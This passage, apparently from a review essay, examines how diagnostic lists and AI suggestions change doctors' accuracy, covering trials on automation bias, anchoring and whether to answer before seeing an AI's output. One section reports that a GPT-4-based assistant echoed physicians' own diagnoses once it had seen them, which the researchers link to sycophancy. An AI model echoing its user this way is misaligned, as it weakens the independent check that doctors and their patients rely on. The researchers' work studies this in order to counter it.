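The cases may explain some of this difference. Each had a strong lure, a more common disease that accounted for some of the symptoms, such as irritable bowel syndrome in a patient with ovarian cancer. The GPs also didn't have to write down the diagnoses they were considering, and the list disappeared once they confirmed they had read it, although they could bring it back.

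Kostopoulou and colleagues think early lists work better because doctors think of a few possible diagnoses within seconds of meeting a patient, and these influence what they ask and how they interpret the answers. A GP who starts with irritable bowel syndrome may never ask the question that would point to cancer, or may explain away an abnormal finding. By the time a late list appears, the GP has gathered evidence with one diagnosis in mind and may find it hard to see the case differently. An early list suggests other diagnoses before this happens.

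The evidence for this explanation is mixed. In the trial, GPs with an early list did not ask for noticeably more information, although they may have asked for different information. The Berlin students did not order more tests either, but the control group already ordered 24 of the 30 available, so there was little room for an increase.

A later study supports the explanation somewhat better. In *Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system* (Kostopoulou, Porat and colleagues, 2017), 34 GPs saw actors playing patients. The GPs were right in 49.5% of consultations without the system and 58.3% with it, and were slightly more certain of their diagnoses with it. They always used the system in their second session, but their accuracy did not clearly improve during either session, so practice probably does not explain the gain. Their notes from the unaided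 consultations were mostly about the diagnosis they finally gave, while their notes with the system also covered other possibilities, as we would expect if the explanation is right. But the system also required GPs to record symptoms during the consultation, and they recorded about seven times as many as without it, which might have broadened their notes anyway.

Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues (2022) tested the explanation directly in three online experiments, reported in *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*. They expected GPs who saw a list to become less certain of their first diagnosis, ask for more information, interpret it more neutrally and change their minds more often. They found none of these effects consistently. In the second experiment, GPs who had seen a list even rated neutral information as slightly more supportive of their first diagnosis than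 GPs who had not.

The researchers suspected that GPs were looking for their own diagnosis on the list and taking its presence as confirmation. For the third experiment, they removed from the list the diagnosis that most GPs gave first. About 19% of GPs who had given that diagnosis then changed it, compared with 9% of those who had seen it on the list and 18% of those who had seen no list. If this effect is real, a list that includes a doctor's own wrong diagnosis may do harm even when it also includes the right one.

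These experiments did not closely replicate the original trial. The GPs had to commit to a diagnosis before they saw the list, so the list was more like a late one than an early one. Each GP also saw only one or two patients, and in the second and third experiments could ask for at most seven pieces of information.

### Lists from language models

Language models can both list diagnoses and discuss the case. *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) compared a Google model called AMIE with web search. The study first appeared in 2023, so the model is now several generations old.

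Twenty clinicians worked on 302 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Two clinicians read each case, and both first wrote a list of possible diagnoses without help. One then revised the list using search engines and medical reference works, and the other could also use AMIE. The right diagnosis was among the first ten on the clinician's list (top-10 accuracy) in 51.7% of cases with AMIE, 44.4% with search and 36.1% without help.

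The published counts show that 36.1% was the starting accuracy of the clinicians who then used search. Those who then used AMIE added the right diagnosis in 73 cases and dropped it in 11, a net gain of 62, so they must have started at about 31%. AMIE therefore raised top-10 accuracy by about 21 points and search raised it by about 8, a larger difference than the headline figures suggest.

AMIE's advantage over search almost disappears if only the top diagnosis on the list counts. Clinicians put the right diagnosis first in 25.2% of cases with AMIE and 24.3% with search. AMIE did more than search to get the right diagnosis onto the list, but little more to help clinicians recognize it.

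Working alone, AMIE included the right diagnosis in 59.1% of its lists, more than the clinicians did with its help. The clinicians may have rejected some correct diagnoses it suggested and never seen others, because they asked AMIE their own questions, about three per case, rather than simply being given its list.

Newer models have produced better lists for more ordinary patients. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, had a later version of AMIE interview 100 patients by text before urgent care appointments at a Boston clinic. The patients' doctors received the transcript, including a list of possible diagnoses. The final diagnosis was on the list in 90% of cases and among the first three entries in 75%. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the lists made the doctors more accurate. The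 90% may also be somewhat too high, because the researchers took the final diagnoses from the patients' records eight weeks later, and AMIE's list may have influenced what the doctors wrote in them.

Comparisons between models and doctors can also depend on how many diagnoses each lists. In *Clinical Decision-Making of Artificial Intelligence vs Medical Professionals in Patients With Syncope*, a study of patients who had fainted, OpenAI's GPT-4o included the final diagnosis in 76% of cases and physicians in 49%. But GPT-4o suggested an average of four diagnoses per patient, while the physicians suggested one and a half. McDuff and colleagues checked for this problem by cutting each of AMIE's lists to the length of the clinician's, and found that it made no difference to AMIE's accuracy.

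A model's settings may also affect the quality of its lists. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (April 2026) described a study by Arya Rao and colleagues in which language models were good at naming the final diagnosis but worse at listing possible ones. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*, the researchers had turned off web search and reasoning, so doctors who use current models with both on may get better lists.

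### Lists in emergency departments

Three of the Berlin researchers later helped run a trial with real patients, *Diagnoses supported by a computerised diagnostic decision support system versus conventional diagnoses* (Hautz, Marcin and colleagues, 2025). It included 1,204 people who came to four Swiss emergency departments with abdominal pain, fever, fainting or vague symptoms such as weakness. The departments alternated between periods of usual care and periods in which physicians were supposed to consult Isabel after examining the patient. Within about two weeks, 18% of patients in each group had died, needed unplanned care, moved unexpectedly to intensive care or received a different diagnosis.

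Hautz and colleagues point out that physicians in studies with written cases have all the relevant information and can make only errors of reasoning. In an emergency department, physicians look after several patients at once, are often interrupted and may never learn about an important symptom. A list of diagnoses can't make up for that missing information. The physicians in their study also discussed every patient with a senior colleague, who may have caught some of the errors that a list would have prevented.

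There were also fewer wrong diagnoses to correct. When physicians worked as usual, only 9% of their diagnoses later changed. The break-even coverage therefore rises from 19% to about 57%, assuming that the other 91% were right and that, as in Berlin, lists prevent half of all errors when they include the right diagnosis and lower accuracy by six points when they do not. Isabel's coverage of 89% in earlier studies is still well above that, but the expected gain would be only three or four points. With Isabel, 7% of diagnoses later changed. This small improvement may be real, but the trial was not large enough to distinguish it from chance.

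## A single suggestion to a doctor

Many AI systems show a doctor one answer, such as a category for a mammogram, a mark on a brain scan or a single diagnosis. The doctor then accepts or rejects it. With only one answer, coverage is the same as the AI's accuracy, which is lower than the coverage of a list from the same system.

With a single suggestion, nothing on the screen competes with an error. A wrong diagnosis on a list appears next to others, one of which may be right. A doctor who doubts a single suggestion has to think of the alternative alone. If the question has many possible answers, the doctor's accuracy when the suggestion is wrong is therefore

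*a0* = chance of rejecting the suggestion × chance of then finding the right answer.

If a doctor rejects 60% of wrong suggestions and finds the right answer after half of those rejections, the doctor is right in only 30% of the cases where the suggestion is wrong. When the question is yes or no, as when software marks a possible tumour, rejecting a wrong answer is enough to reach the right one.

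### A simulated AI for mammograms

Radiologists give each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide what to do next. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists categorise 50 mammograms with suggestions that the researchers had chosen but presented as an AI system's. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

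| Average experience with mammograms | Radiologists | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 13 months | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| About 11 years | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestions were right, so a test that used only correct suggestions would not have shown the difference between them. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still less than half the time. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* reports that the least experienced radiologists typically rated the AI's accuracy at nine out of ten and their own skill at two.

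The 60-point gap for novices combines the gain from right suggestions with the loss from wrong ones. The experiment can't separate the two, because no radiologist in it worked without suggestions. If 70% of suggestions are right, as in the second set, these figures give novices an average accuracy of about 62%. The system would then help novices who are right 50% of the time without it and harm those who are right 70% of the time without it. The right and wrong suggestions also came with different mammograms, some of which may have been harder than others.

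In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) adds that systems in clinical use make far fewer errors than 12 in 40, and that no patient's care depended on the answers. People may also respond differently when errors are rare. The review includes a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women in which radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, without a larger share of false alarms. A system can evidently mislead some radiologists on some images and still help overall.

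### The same scans with and without AI

The harm is easier to measure when the same people read the same scans twice, once with AI and once without. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) did this with nine radiologists and 20 brain scans, with at least four weeks between readings. The radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery. Commercial software marked suspected aneurysms, and in half of the scans at least one mark was a false alarm, most often a harmless loop in a blood vessel.

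Without the software, the three novices rated an aneurysm "certainly absent" at the false-alarm sites in 19 of 30 readings. With it, they did so in 7, and they recommended a follow-up MRI scan 21 times instead of 9. The three most experienced radiologists chose "certainly absent" 19 times both with and without the software.

The novices also gained the most. They found 69% of the real aneurysms on their own and all of them with the software. The radiologists overwhelmingly considered a missed aneurysm much worse than a false alarm, so they might well accept this trade. However, Kim and colleagues selected scans in which the software had found an aneurysm or raised a false alarm, so their results provide little evidence about aneurysms that the software misses.

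Experience protected radiologists more fully here than in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because a mark on a scan is easier to check than a BI-RADS category. An expert can look at the marked spot and see that it is a loop. But each group had only three radiologists, so this is weak evidence that experts won't be misled. Two of the nine also said they would feel compelled to follow up a mark for legal reasons even if they doubted it, so some radiologists who follow an AI's suggestion may not believe it.

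An AI system can also mislead readers by leaving a cancer unmarked. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a 2026 study by Yan Chen and colleagues, in which ten readers examined 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, with a commercial AI system. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. They seem to have taken the lack of a mark as a sign that the breast was healthy.

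Oddly, the readers did better with the AI than without it on the 14 healthy mammograms that it had wrongly marked, clearing 39% of them with its help and 21% alone. Each mark came with a suspicion score, and a low score may have reassured readers who were already worried. On one healthy mammogram, the AI marked three spots with scores of 35% or less. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm on it when working alone, but only two did with the AI.

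Both changes could mean only that readers had become less ready to call anything cancer. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, found the same pattern in a larger set of 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. Without AI, their radiologists caught 81% of the cancers and cleared 67% of the healthy women. With AI, they caught 75% and cleared 86%. The radiologists became better at telling cancer from healthy tissue, since discriminability rose from about 1.3 to 1.8 on the usual bell-curve assumptions. They missed more cancers because they also adopted a stricter criterion. The AI's threshold for flagging a mammogram came from ordinary screening, in which few women have cancer, and the radiologists moved towards that threshold.

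The radiologists dropped 168 suspicions when they had the AI's output, and 111 of those women were healthy. About two-thirds of the changes were therefore correct, although some might have happened on any second reading. In this set, the changes did good overall only if a missed cancer is less than about twice as bad as an unnecessary recall, and few patients would accept that weighting. In ordinary screening, a much larger share of the dropped suspicions would be false alarms.

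### Advice from a chatbot

A doctor can check a mark on a scan by looking at the spot. But Sánchez points out that checking a chatbot's diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as working out the diagnosis from the start. Training doctors to use chatbots critically might help.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course on how language models work, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o), and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

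Physicians who received unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for the quality of their reasoning, and those who received a set in which half were altered scored 73.3%. The difference was 14 points after statistical adjustment. The first group's top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases and the second group's in 76.1%. The second group's averages include cases with unaltered recommendations, so the loss in cases with altered ones was probably larger.

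The course did not make the physicians immune to flawed advice. It may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. It also had no group working without the chatbot, so it can't show whether physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, an earlier trial in Pakistan, did include such a group. Trained physicians scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% with only conventional resources. If physicians in the later trial would also have scored 42.6% without the chatbot, even those with the altered set gained from using it. But physicians with unaltered advice scored 13 points higher in the later trial than in the earlier one, so the cases, the marking or the model probably differed, and the score without a chatbot may have differed too.

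### How far advice moves an estimate

When the answer is a number, people can accept part of a suggestion. Researchers measure how far they move towards it with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial).

If a pathologist first estimates that 20% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, then settles on 30% after seeing an AI system's estimate of 40%, the pathologist has given the advice a weight of (30 − 20) / (40 − 20), or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, 1 means they adopted it completely, and a negative weight means they moved away from it.

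Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to make such estimates for 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimates in view. In each round, the experts had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The average weight was 0.51, on a version of the measure that always falls between 0 and 1. It was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it.

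With the AI's help, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But genetic tests on a tumour sample need a minimum share of tumour cells, so Rosbach and colleagues also counted how often the experts put an image on the wrong side of a 25% threshold. Of the 560 estimates made with the AI, 38 moved from the right side to the wrong side in line with wrong advice, and 29 moved the other way in line with correct advice. Nineteen of the harmful moves occurred with the countdown and 19 without it, but time pressure made the resulting errors larger.

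A weight of about half is not necessarily too high. If the errors of the person and the AI are independent, and neither tends to guess too high or too low, then the weight that gives the most accurate final estimate is

best weight = *p*² / (*p*² + *q*²),

where *p* is the typical size of the person's errors and *q* that of the AI's. If the two are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5. If the person's errors are twice as large, it is 0.8.

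Time pressure made the experts' unaided errors about 13% larger, so they had good reason to rely more on the AI. If the AI's errors were as large as the experts' unaided errors without time pressure, the best weight to give its suggestion would rise from 0.50 to 0.56 under time pressure, close to the rise that Rosbach and colleagues measured. That assumption about the AI may be wrong, but the calculation shows that greater reliance under time pressure can be sensible.

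The two-week gap makes the measured weights hard to interpret. Suppose an image contains 40% tumour cells, the AI's estimate is also 40%, and a pathologist says 30% the first time. If she says 35% two weeks later without looking at the AI's estimate, her weight of advice is still 0.5. The version of the measure the researchers used makes this worse, because it ignores the direction of the change. If she had said 20% the second time, moving away from the advice, she would still have scored 0.33.

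The same problem affects a more encouraging result. In a regression, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. The experts may have been good at spotting bad advice. But if a first estimate was far off by bad luck, a second would usually be closer to the truth, and so closer to a good AI estimate, even without help. A group that repeated the task without AI would have shown how much of the change in estimates was due to the advice.

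### Bias or reasonable trust

Rosbach and colleagues treat movement towards the AI's estimates as anchoring. Jason Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, objects to this use of the term in similar research. In the classic demonstration of anchoring, from 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. People who saw 10 guessed 25% on average, and those who saw 65 guessed 45%. The number seemed random to them, so they had no reason to let it affect their answers, whereas an AI system's answer is usually evidence of the correct one.

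Collins's main example is a 2022 study by Charvi Rastogi and colleagues, in which online workers predicted whether students would pass a course. The researchers told the workers that an AI model was 85% accurate and chose practice questions that matched this figure. In one experiment, the model was then right only about 60% of the time. When it was wrong, workers who saw its predictions did worse than those who did not, and the researchers attributed this to anchoring bias. Collins replies that the workers had used the information they were given, and that a decision can turn out badly without being biased.

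A calculation supports Collins. Suppose that a worker is right 70% of the time alone, and that her errors are independent of the model's. If the model is 85% accurate, then when the two disagree, the chance that the model is right is

(0.85 × 0.30) / (0.85 × 0.30 + 0.15 × 0.70) = 71%.

If the model is only 60% accurate, the chance is 39%. The worker should follow the model if she believes what the researchers told her, but keep her own answer if she knows the model's true accuracy. Much the same applies to a novice radiologist in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, who doubted her own skill and had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row. Such errors can still harm patients, but the reason for them affects what would prevent them.

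Collins thinks people more often rely on AI too little than too much. He cites Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, who reviewed 106 studies and found that people and AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone. Sánchez describes a trial with a similar result. Physicians scored 76% on difficult cases with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

To separate anchoring from reasonable trust, researchers need to know how much trust the advice deserved. The cleanest test would use advice that people know is worthless, such as a BI-RADS category drawn at random in front of the radiologist, because any influence would then be anchoring. None of the medical experiments above did this.

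Researchers could also tell people an AI system's true accuracy on the cases they are judging, and compare how much weight people give the advice with how much they should. Experiments with secretly altered advice, such as those of Dratsch and colleagues and the Pakistani researchers, don't allow a fair comparison. Experiments with real software don't either if the researchers fill the test with its mistakes. Kim and colleagues, for instance, showed radiologists five correct marks, then gave them a set of scans in which half contained false alarms.

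Sánchez cites an experiment that varied only the apparent source of wrong advice. The advice misled physicians about equally whether it was labelled as coming from an AI system or a human expert. This counts against automation bias in the strict sense, which arises only with machines. The result fits anchoring, and it also fits reasonable trust if the physicians thought the two sources were about equally reliable.

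The order of events can also help show whether a doctor is anchoring on the AI's suggestion. Someone who weighs all the evidence properly should reach the same answer whether the suggestion comes before or after their own reading, while anchoring should be strongest when the suggestion comes first. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports on an experiment by Filippo Pesapane and colleagues, who had six radiologists read 200 mammograms and secretly shifted 30% of an AI system's recommendations by one category. The radiologists followed the wrong recommendation in 36.1% of cases when they saw it first and 33.9% when they saw it after an initial reading. This difference is little sign of anchoring, although the researchers counted errors somewhat differently in the two conditions.

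If doctors follow wrong advice because they reasonably trust its source, telling them to be more sceptical may only make their criterion for accepting advice stricter. Collins notes that in Rastogi and colleagues' experiment, the conditions that made workers follow wrong predictions less often also made them follow right ones less often, so accuracy hardly changed. To be more accurate, doctors need some way to tell which suggestions are wrong.

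The radiologists in Pesapane and colleagues' study followed the altered recommendations only about half as often when they also saw heatmaps of the areas that had influenced the AI. They still benefited from good advice. Their accuracy on the unaltered cases was 90.1% with the AI and heatmaps, compared with 86.2% when they worked alone. However, the heatmap session always came last. The heatmaps may also have matched the AI's original recommendations better than the altered ones, making the errors easier to spot than they would be in practice.

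*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested two signals of a chatbot's reliability in a trial with 72 physicians trained in AI. The physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, and the recommendations for three of them contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the chatbot's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a reliability rating with a coloured traffic light. The researchers derived these ratings from three other language models. The physicians who saw the signals scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. Because they saw both signals, the trial can't show which one helped, but the result suggests that physicians follow some wrong advice because they can't tell it from the rest.

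## Answering before or after seeing the AI's answer

Researchers often advise people to commit to an answer before they look at the AI's. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports that a group who studied AI help with skin diseases suggest making users give a diagnosis before showing them the AI's suggestions.

Answering first keeps a checker's answers independent of the AI's errors. Suppose a doctor answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions with an AI system that gets 150 of them wrong. On her own, she is right 70% of the time, both overall and on the questions the AI gets wrong. If she answers first, she will disagree with the AI on 105 of its 150 errors, and each disagreement is a reason to look again. If she sees the AI's answers first and adopts half of them without thinking, she will disagree with it on only about 52 of its errors.

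But noticing a disagreement only helps if she then resolves it well. If she always keeps her first answer, she stays at 70%, however good the AI is. People do tend to hold on to their own answers, like the GPs who saw a list of diagnoses late and gained little from it. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people solved puzzles and then saw an AI system's answers. When the two disagreed, people switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time if they had been least confident in their own, and 36% if most confident. Some of this is sensible, since confident people are often right. In *First Impressions* (2026), people who had already read a set of online reviews often didn't revise their opinion at all after seeing an AI summary of them.

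### A trial with 70 physicians

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared answering before and after seeing the AI's answer, with 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. The physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. The AI, a version of GPT-4 with custom instructions, offered five diagnoses and seven next steps.

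In the AI-first group, 27 physicians pasted the case into the system and wrote their answers with its help. The other 43, the AI-second group, first answered using conventional resources such as PubMed and Google. They then gave the AI the case and their answers, and it produced its own analysis and a table comparing that analysis with theirs. After reading both, they kept or revised their answers.

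The AI-first group scored 85% on average and the AI-second group 82%, compared with 75% for conventional resources alone. The AI scored 87% by itself. The three-point difference between the two groups may be due to chance. Its 95% confidence interval ran from about 2 points in favour of AI-second to 8 points in favour of AI-first, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points.

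The AI-first group did score higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts a doctor would act on. Its lead was 8.9 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 1 to 16. These parts carry only four of the 19 points for each case, so the lead adds less than two percentage points to the overall score. This was also one of several secondary comparisons, so the difference might not appear in another trial.

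No group worked without AI throughout. The 75% comes from the AI-second group's first answers, so reconsidering the case may explain some of that group's seven-point gain.

The first answers also make it possible to count how often physicians did worse after consulting the AI. In the AI-second group, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12 (8%), usually by a single point. The same count isn't possible for the AI-first group, because those physicians wrote nothing down before seeing the AI's analysis. Some of them may have given up better answers than the ones they submitted. For the same reason, a hospital that always shows the AI's answer first could not tell from its records how often its doctors over-rely on the system.

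### When the AI copies the doctor

Having the doctor answer first is meant to keep the doctor's opinion and the AI's independent. In this trial they often were not independent, because the AI received the doctor's answers before generating its own.

Everett and colleagues noticed this in the transcripts and checked 29 cases from each group. They compared the AI's diagnoses with the three that physicians in the AI-second group had first written down. The AI's list included all three in 48% of cases when it had been given the physician's answers, and in 3% (one case out of 29) when it had not. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. The AI had instructions to finish its own analysis before considering the physician's.

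This was an unplanned check on only two of the six patient cases, but the difference is large. Everett and colleagues connect it to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users, which may arise because people rate agreeable answers more highly during training. A less worrying possibility is that the AI listed the physician's diagnoses in order to comment on them. In either case, a list of five that includes the physician's three can add only two that the physician had not considered. If one of the physician's diagnoses is wrong, the physician may also take its presence on the AI's list as confirmation.

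Better instructions may not solve the problem. Duricic and Lacic (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, studied language models that grade or classify text and can see an earlier score or label. In their test on industry data, wrong labels blocked 48% of error corrections and turned about 10% of correct judgements into errors. Neither warning the models to disregard the labels nor having them reason step by step reduced the total effect.

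A more reliable solution is to hide the doctor's answer from the AI. The AI can analyse the case in a separate conversation, and the doctor can see the result after answering. The trial did not test this, so we can't tell how much of the AI-first advantage came from the AI copying the doctor's answer and how much from doctors' attachment to their first answers.

### Radiologists who rarely changed their minds

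In an earlier study, the software could not copy its users' answers, because it analysed only X-ray images. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to examine 40 X-rays of dogs and decide which of 33 possible findings were present in each. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start. The other eight recorded their own answers first, and could revise them after seeing the AI's output.

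The radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's answer agreed with it on 89% of findings, compared with 91% for those who saw it first. Both figures are high because most findings were obviously absent. The AI's influence is clearer for findings where its confidence was near 60%, the threshold at which it flagged a finding as present.

| AI's confidence that the finding was present | Reported by radiologists who saw the AI first | Reported by radiologists who answered first |
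|---|---|---|
| 55–59% (no flag) | 20% | 25% |
| 60–65% (flag) | 48% | 40% |

Findings just below and just above the threshold should look much alike, so most of the jump between the rows probably comes from the flag. The jump is 28 points for radiologists who saw the AI first and 15 for those who answered first. The order made little difference for findings that would need immediate care. When the AI flagged one of these, radiologists who saw the AI first reported it 67% of the time, and those who answered first reported it 65% of the time. For less urgent findings, the rates were 76% and 65%. Radiologists may have checked more carefully when a finding would need immediate care.

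The radiologists who answered first made almost no use of the AI's answers. They changed 70 of their 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those on which they and the AI had disagreed, a weight of advice close to zero. Yet the AI was more accurate, getting 94% of findings right compared with their 90%. The radiologists who saw the AI's answers first did little better, at 91%.

Fogliato and colleagues also looked separately at findings on which radiologists usually agree, where the right answer is clearest. When the AI was right about these, radiologists who saw its answer first were right 96% of the time and those who answered first 94%. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 62% and 66%. Answering first made radiologists follow the AI less, whether it was right or wrong. But with so few radiologists, both differences in accuracy could be due to chance.

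### Deference among doctors and the public

The skin disease study that Zewe describes also compared the two orders. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, had 623 members of the public judge whether moles were cancerous, and 153 primary care physicians diagnose a range of skin conditions. Everyone saw 12 images, and the AI was right on ten for the public and on nine or ten for most physicians. Some participants also saw an explanation, such as a heatmap or a paragraph from a language model.

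Final accuracy was about the same in both orders. But Xu and colleagues counted "deferential" participants, who were right only on images that the AI got right. Showing the AI's answer first raised their share by about 8 percentage points among the public, which was not statistically significant. Among physicians who read a language model's explanation, their share rose by 19 points, the largest increase for any type of explanation. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, Xu calls this a form of automation bias.

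The physicians' result is weaker evidence than it seems. Without AI, they named the right condition first only 11.5% of the time. A physician with that accuracy who ignored the AI would still have a 78% chance of missing both of two images that the AI got wrong, and so of being counted as deferential. The comparison of final accuracy is also uneven, because participants who answered first could see the AI's prediction when they gave their final answers, while those who saw the AI first gave theirs after the prediction had disappeared. In the abstract of the version published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, the team wrote only that showing the AI's diagnosis first "may lead to stronger anchoring bias".

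### Interfaces that make people think first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested the advice on an easier task. They showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar low-carbohydrate one. A simulated AI, which identified the right ingredient 75% of the time, suggested replacements and explained them.

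Some workers saw the suggestion immediately. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think, which Buçinca and colleagues call cognitive forcing functions. One required an answer before showing the suggestion, another made workers wait 30 seconds for it, and the third showed it only if they clicked a button.

On questions the AI got wrong, workers without AI picked the right ingredient to replace 49% of the time. Those who saw the AI's suggestion immediately did so 8% of the time, and those with a forcing design, which made them think, 27%. The forcing design therefore prevented nearly half of the drop in accuracy. But over all the questions, the two groups with AI did almost equally well, at 56% and 57%, compared with 42% without AI.

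Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three forcing designs, so people may not need to commit to an answer first. Having thirty seconds to form an opinion may help as much, without giving them a written answer to defend. However, workers found the forcing designs more complex than seeing the suggestion at once.

### Why average scores hide the effect of order

If an AI is right three-quarters of the time, following it is correct on three-quarters of the questions that make up an average score. The average can therefore hide a large effect, as it does in the results for meals. Buçinca and colleagues report accuracy over all questions and on those the AI got wrong. From these figures, accuracy on the questions it got right works out to about 72% for people who saw the suggestion immediately and 67% for those with a forcing design.

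| | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | AI accuracy at which the orders tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fogliato and colleagues: AI shown first | 96% | 62% | 67% |
| Fogliato and colleagues: own answer first | 94% | 66% | 67% |
| Buçinca and colleagues: AI shown immediately | 72% | 8% | 79% |
| Buçinca and colleagues: forcing designs | 67% | 27% | 79% |

The last column applies the break-even formula to the choice between showing the AI's answer early and showing it late. For the meals, showing it early gains 5 points when the AI is right and loses 19 when it is wrong, so the two orders do equally well when the AI's accuracy is 19 / (5 + 19), or 79%. The simulated AI was right 75% of the time, close to this value, so the averages were nearly equal. If it had been right 90% of the time and people had behaved the same way, those who saw its suggestion immediately would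 have been right 66% of the time and those with a forcing design 63%. If it had been right 60% of the time, the figures would have been 46% and 51%. The break-even accuracies are rough estimates, especially for the radiologists, and they would be higher if accepting a wrong answer did more harm than rejecting a right one.

This may explain why Everett and colleagues found an advantage in seeing the AI's answer first. Their AI did better alone than the physicians did with conventional resources, so physicians who followed it more closely usually benefited. *Timing of Algorithmic Advice*, an INSEAD working paper, reports two experiments with teams making predictions. Teams generally did better when they received an algorithm's advice early, because they adopted it more readily. But when the algorithm was poor, relying on its early advice made them do worse. Early advice also led teams to put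 less effort into understanding the problem, which may not hurt them until they face a problem without good advice.

An experiment in *Designing AI-Based Work Processes* fits this account less easily. Physicians did best, and were better at telling right advice from wrong, when the AI's advice came after their own diagnosis. They also benefited more from good advice that contradicted their first diagnosis, whereas Fogliato and colleagues' radiologists mostly ignored such advice. These physicians had to think aloud, which may have made them examine the AI's reasoning more closely than they would in a clinic. If so, answering first works best when people also have to explain how they settled each disagreement.

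Answering first gives little protection against a wrong suggestion that seems well supported. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions alone and with a language model that cited sources. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. Physicians who had been right on their own resisted the model's wrong answers 92% of the time if they judged that no source supported the answer, but only 35% of the time if they thought at least one did.

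A system could also choose the order case by case, showing its answer early when it is confident and late when it is not. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 low-confidence questions, of which the AI model got only 46 (38%) right, far below both values at which the orders tie. Seeing the model's top two answers helped people on the questions it got right but not on the others, where they adopted wrong answers more often than not. People who instead worked on smaller parts of each question, without seeing the model's answers, did not show this pattern.

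## Candidate lists for faces and fingerprints

Police forces and passport offices use software to search large databases for a face or a fingerprint. The software scores every stored image for similarity to the new one and returns those with the highest scores, sometimes eight and sometimes hundreds. A person then decides whether any of them is a match.

The wrong candidates on such a list are all strong lures, because the software picks the strangers who most resemble the person it is searching for. If that person is not in the database, everyone on the list is a lookalike.

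Larger databases contain closer lookalikes. If strangers' similarity to a given face follows a bell curve, the most similar of ten random strangers will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, the most similar of a thousand about 3.2, and the most similar of a million about 4.9. A larger database doesn't make the right person's own photo any more similar to that face, so the photo stands out less from the other images on the list.

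### Searching for duplicate passports

The Australian Passport Office searches its database for people who already hold a passport under another name. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) recreated this task with real passport photos. For each applicant, the office's software picked the eight most similar faces from more than a million. In half the lists, the researchers replaced the least similar face with an older photo of the applicant. Participants had to find the applicant or say the applicant was not there.

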